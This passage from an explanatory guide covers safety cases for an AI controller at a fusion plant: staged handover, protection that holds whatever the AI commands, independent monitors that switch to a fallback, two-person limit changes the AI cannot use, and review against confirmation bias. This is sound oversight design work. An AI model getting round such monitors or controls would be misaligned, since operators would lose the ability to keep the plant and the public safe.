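British regulators used a robotic glovebox in a 2023 trial with industry. According to *Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, by ONR and the Environment Agency, the participants did not think the AI's reliability could be quantified. Where a failure could have significant consequences, they advised assuming that the AI will fail. For the glovebox, their main engineering remedy was a container that could withstand any force the arm could exert. The equivalent in a fusion plant is protection that works whatever the AI commands.

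ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) summarises newer research that found no suitable way to assure an AI whose failure would have serious consequences. It also reports signs that a suitable design around the AI may be enough in some applications. Neither report is a formal regulatory position.

### A model argument for the example plant

The following top claim would suit the example plant, with illustrative figures throughout: *the AI controller may adjust power between 80% and 100% with no operator standing by, while the plant suffers no more than 0.1 damaging events a year and no accident exposes anyone off the site to more than 1 rem.*

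| Supporting claim | Evidence | Fact that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Public safety:** the dose stays below 1 rem whatever the AI commands | Dose calculation using the most harmful commands the equipment can carry out | A harmful command missing from the calculation, or a shutdown that depends on the AI's network |
| **Demands:** protection has to act no more than 30 times a year | Count from the same AI version with staff present | A count that no longer supports the limit |
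| **Protection:** the fallback controller and interlock system both fail on fewer than 1 demand in 300 | Injected faults, repeated trip tests, analysis of shared causes | One fault that disables both |
| **Boundary:** the monitor switches to the fallback in time | Measured delays and tests of all four boundary cases | One late or missing switch |
| **Configuration:** the plant in service matches the plant that engineers tested | Software records, calibrations, reference pulses | An unapproved change, or a reference pulse outside its limits |

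The limits on demands and on protection failures together meet the target of 0.1 damaging events a year. The boundary claim supports the protection claim. If the configuration has changed, all the evidence is no longer useful.

The owner can assume total AI failure when calculating the public dose, but not when calculating damage to the machine. If the AI's actions required the protection system to act in each of the plant's 3,000 yearly pulses, and that system failed once in every 300 attempts, there would be ten damaging events a year. The machine's safety therefore depends partly on the AI's measured behaviour, and the owner should tell its insurer this.

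The protection claim is the weakest, because tests without a plasma cannot show how well the pellets protect the wall.

### The order of the stages

An owner might expect to hand over control in six stages: the AI observes, advises, acts within narrow limits with staff present, adjusts power unattended, runs planned shutdowns, and finally runs startup. The first four stages are in a sensible order because observing changes nothing, an operator can reject advice, and the fallback can usually reverse a small power change.

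However, startup should be handed over before shutdown. A ramp-down begins at full current, and the margin below the density limit can shrink during the descent. A startup begins with little energy in the plasma, and at a fixed density the margin widens as the current rises. If a startup fails early, the plant loses little more than one pulse.

The owner can reduce the risk of handing over startup and ramp-down by first letting the AI control them only at low current. On a machine like SPARC, the AI might at first control startup only up to 2 megaamperes, then pass control to a conventional controller. Later it might take over the end of a ramp-down, again below 2 megaamperes. The owner would raise each limit in small steps.

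| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Limits | Monitoring | Event that sends the plant back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI observes | Successful simulator and hardware tests | No connection to actuators | Missed deadlines, departures from the domain | A crash or an unexplained missed deadline; back to testing |
| 2. AI advises | 300 pulses without such an event | Slow decisions only; operator enters each change | Bad advice, and how often operators follow it | Advice that would have made the interlock system act |
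| 3. AI acts with staff present | 300 pulses without such advice; successful handover tests | Flat-top only; 95–100% power at first, later 80–100% | Demands, handover times, staff interventions | A late handover, or an AI error that reaches the interlock system |
| 4. AI adjusts power unattended | 3,000 pulses across the full power range, with at most 20 demands and no essential staff intervention | 80–100% power; no restart after a trip | As before, from a remote control room, plus weekly reference pulses | Eight demands in a month, a late handover, or an event that needed someone on site |
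| 5. AI runs startup | Simulator checked on real startups; 300 observed silently | Staff present; below 2 megaamperes at first | Current, density and position against the plan | A disruption above 2 megaamperes, or more than 1 failed startup in 20 |
| 6. AI runs planned shutdowns | Simulator checked on real ramp-downs; 300 observed silently | Staff present; below 2 megaamperes at first; fallback handles unplanned stops | Current and energy left when the plasma ends | A disruption above 2 megaamperes, or any use of pellets |

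The pulse counts are illustrative. At 3,000 pulses a year, the plant would need at least 14 months to reach unattended operation. Twenty demands in 3,000 pulses would show, with 95% confidence, that the plant averages fewer than 30 a year. A plant that averaged 30 a year would have a month with eight or more only about once in 20 years, so eight in a month is a good reason to return to an earlier stage.

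Fast coil control leaves no time for advice, so it would go from silent observation to short trials within narrow limits.

Operators can also mask the AI's failures by correcting them. If an operator corrects the density during stage 3, the pulse looks normal, but it might have ended in a disruption if the plant had been unattended. Engineers should replay every intervention in the simulator without the operator, and count it as essential if the automatic protection would not have coped. Even 3,000 pulses without an essential intervention support only the claim that fewer than 1 pulse in 1,000 would need one, which could still mean up to three a year. Before removing the crew, the owner has to show that the likely failures would reduce output but not damage the machine.

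Before that step, the fallback controller must also have completed ramp-downs from power levels across the full range without staff help. An unattended plant needs a reliable way to stop, but the AI does not have to provide it.

Evidence from one task does not automatically carry over to the next. ONR and the Environment Agency advise developers to assume that existing training data are inadequate when an AI moves to a new phase of operation. A year of good power control is therefore little evidence of how well the AI will handle startup. The startup and shutdown stages begin with staff present again, and each task needs its own record of staffed operation before it can run unattended.

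The owner should list in advance the events that require a return to staffed operation, and make that return without a vote when one occurs, since the pressure to keep producing power will be strongest after a fault. If the owner has dismissed the crew, the plant has to stay shut down until a qualified crew arrives.

ONR considers it prudent to begin with strict controls and relax those that experience shows to be unnecessary. The owner has to design for this from the start, for example by making power limits adjustable under a two-person procedure that the AI cannot use.

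### After approval

Approval covers the plant as it was at the time, so staff should afterwards report every late handover, operator override, unexplained AI command and demand on the protection system, even if nothing broke. Regulators' reporting rules will miss many of these events. In the United States, holders of radioactive-materials licences must report certain failures of required safety equipment, normally within 24 hours, but they would not usually have to report an AI error that the protection system caught. Owners should therefore share such reports voluntarily. If one plant finds a dangerous fault, others with the same software should go back a stage until engineers show that the fault cannot affect them.

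Drift checks need a measurement that the AI does not produce. ONR and the Environment Agency suggest separate monitoring systems that can put the AI into a known safe state when its behaviour moves outside set limits. On the example plant, the monitor could hand control to the fallback if the weekly reference pulse drifted too far from the original.

Equipment can age past an assumption in the safety case without breaking. Suppose the case allows 10 milliseconds for the fallback's first effective command. The latest test measured 9.6 milliseconds, and the delay is growing by 0.2 milliseconds a year. At that rate, the boundary claim will stop holding in about two years, so maintenance staff should replace the slow part before then. The case should list every such limit for the people who maintain the equipment.

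ONR recommends deciding in advance how much work to repeat after a change to the AI, because not every change needs complete revalidation. A new display label might need only a software check, while a retrained network needs the full series of tests described earlier. After those tests, the new version should run with staff present until its own record supports the limit on demands. That takes 300 pulses, or about five weeks, if no demand occurs, and longer if one does.

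A supplier may also change the AI without realising that the change affects the plant. ONR points out that legal responsibility stays with the plant's operator. The contract should therefore require notice of every change, access to the test evidence and a way to reinstall the previous version.

### Do safety cases confirm what their authors believe?

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared it widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. They left about 40% of the hazards open. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

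Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence against it. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) also lists confirmation bias among the published criticisms, along with poor guidance on building arguments and difficulty in expressing uncertainty.

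Fusion developers could easily fall into the same habit. After a thousand clean pulses at flat-top, a team may treat the controller as proven and assume the next odd result is a sensor fault.

Defenders of safety cases recommend independent challenge. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed in that role. A reviewer who only reads the safety case sees only the evidence its authors chose. On a fusion plant, independent reviewers should have their own simulator time, a sealed set of test pulses and the authority to inject faults. They should report to the person who signs the case, and their pay should not depend on approval.

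Stated defeaters, like those in the model argument, give the safety case's writers something specific to look for. They work only if the list includes objections the writers cannot already answer, so the challengers should write some of the defeaters. Any unresolved defeater should appear beside the top claim, where the person signing will see it.

Measured safety indicators are used to test the safety case after approval. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for indicators tied to the claims in the case. The limit of eight demands a month is one example. Indicators work well for frequent warning signs but poorly for rare failures, because a plant could meet every indicator until its first serious accident.

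Leveson's criticism convincingly describes how people behave, but it does not require owners to abandon safety cases. Hawkins and colleagues list her own hazard-analysis method, STPA, among the techniques for studying operation outside the domain. An owner can search for ways the plant could fail, as she recommends, and use the results to decide whether to sign the case. Little direct evidence shows that any of these remedies prevents accidents, so the plant's physical protection must not depend on them.

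| How a safety case fails | Sign to look for |
|---|---|
| The authors start from the conclusion | No failed test appears in the evidence, or past success closes a hazard |
| The owner approves before the work is complete | Hazards remain open with no owner or date |
| The case describes a different plant | Software versions or sensor lists do not match the control room |
| Staff have been compensating for the AI | The records count clean pulses but omit interventions |
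| Two layers share a hidden weakness | Both give wrong readings or alarms at the same moment |
| The operating domain grows without new evidence | Staff widen a limit soon after the AI reaches it |
| Reviewers have no real independence | They have never delayed an approval or run a test of their own |
| Nobody uses the case after approval | Operators cannot say which claim an alarm affects |
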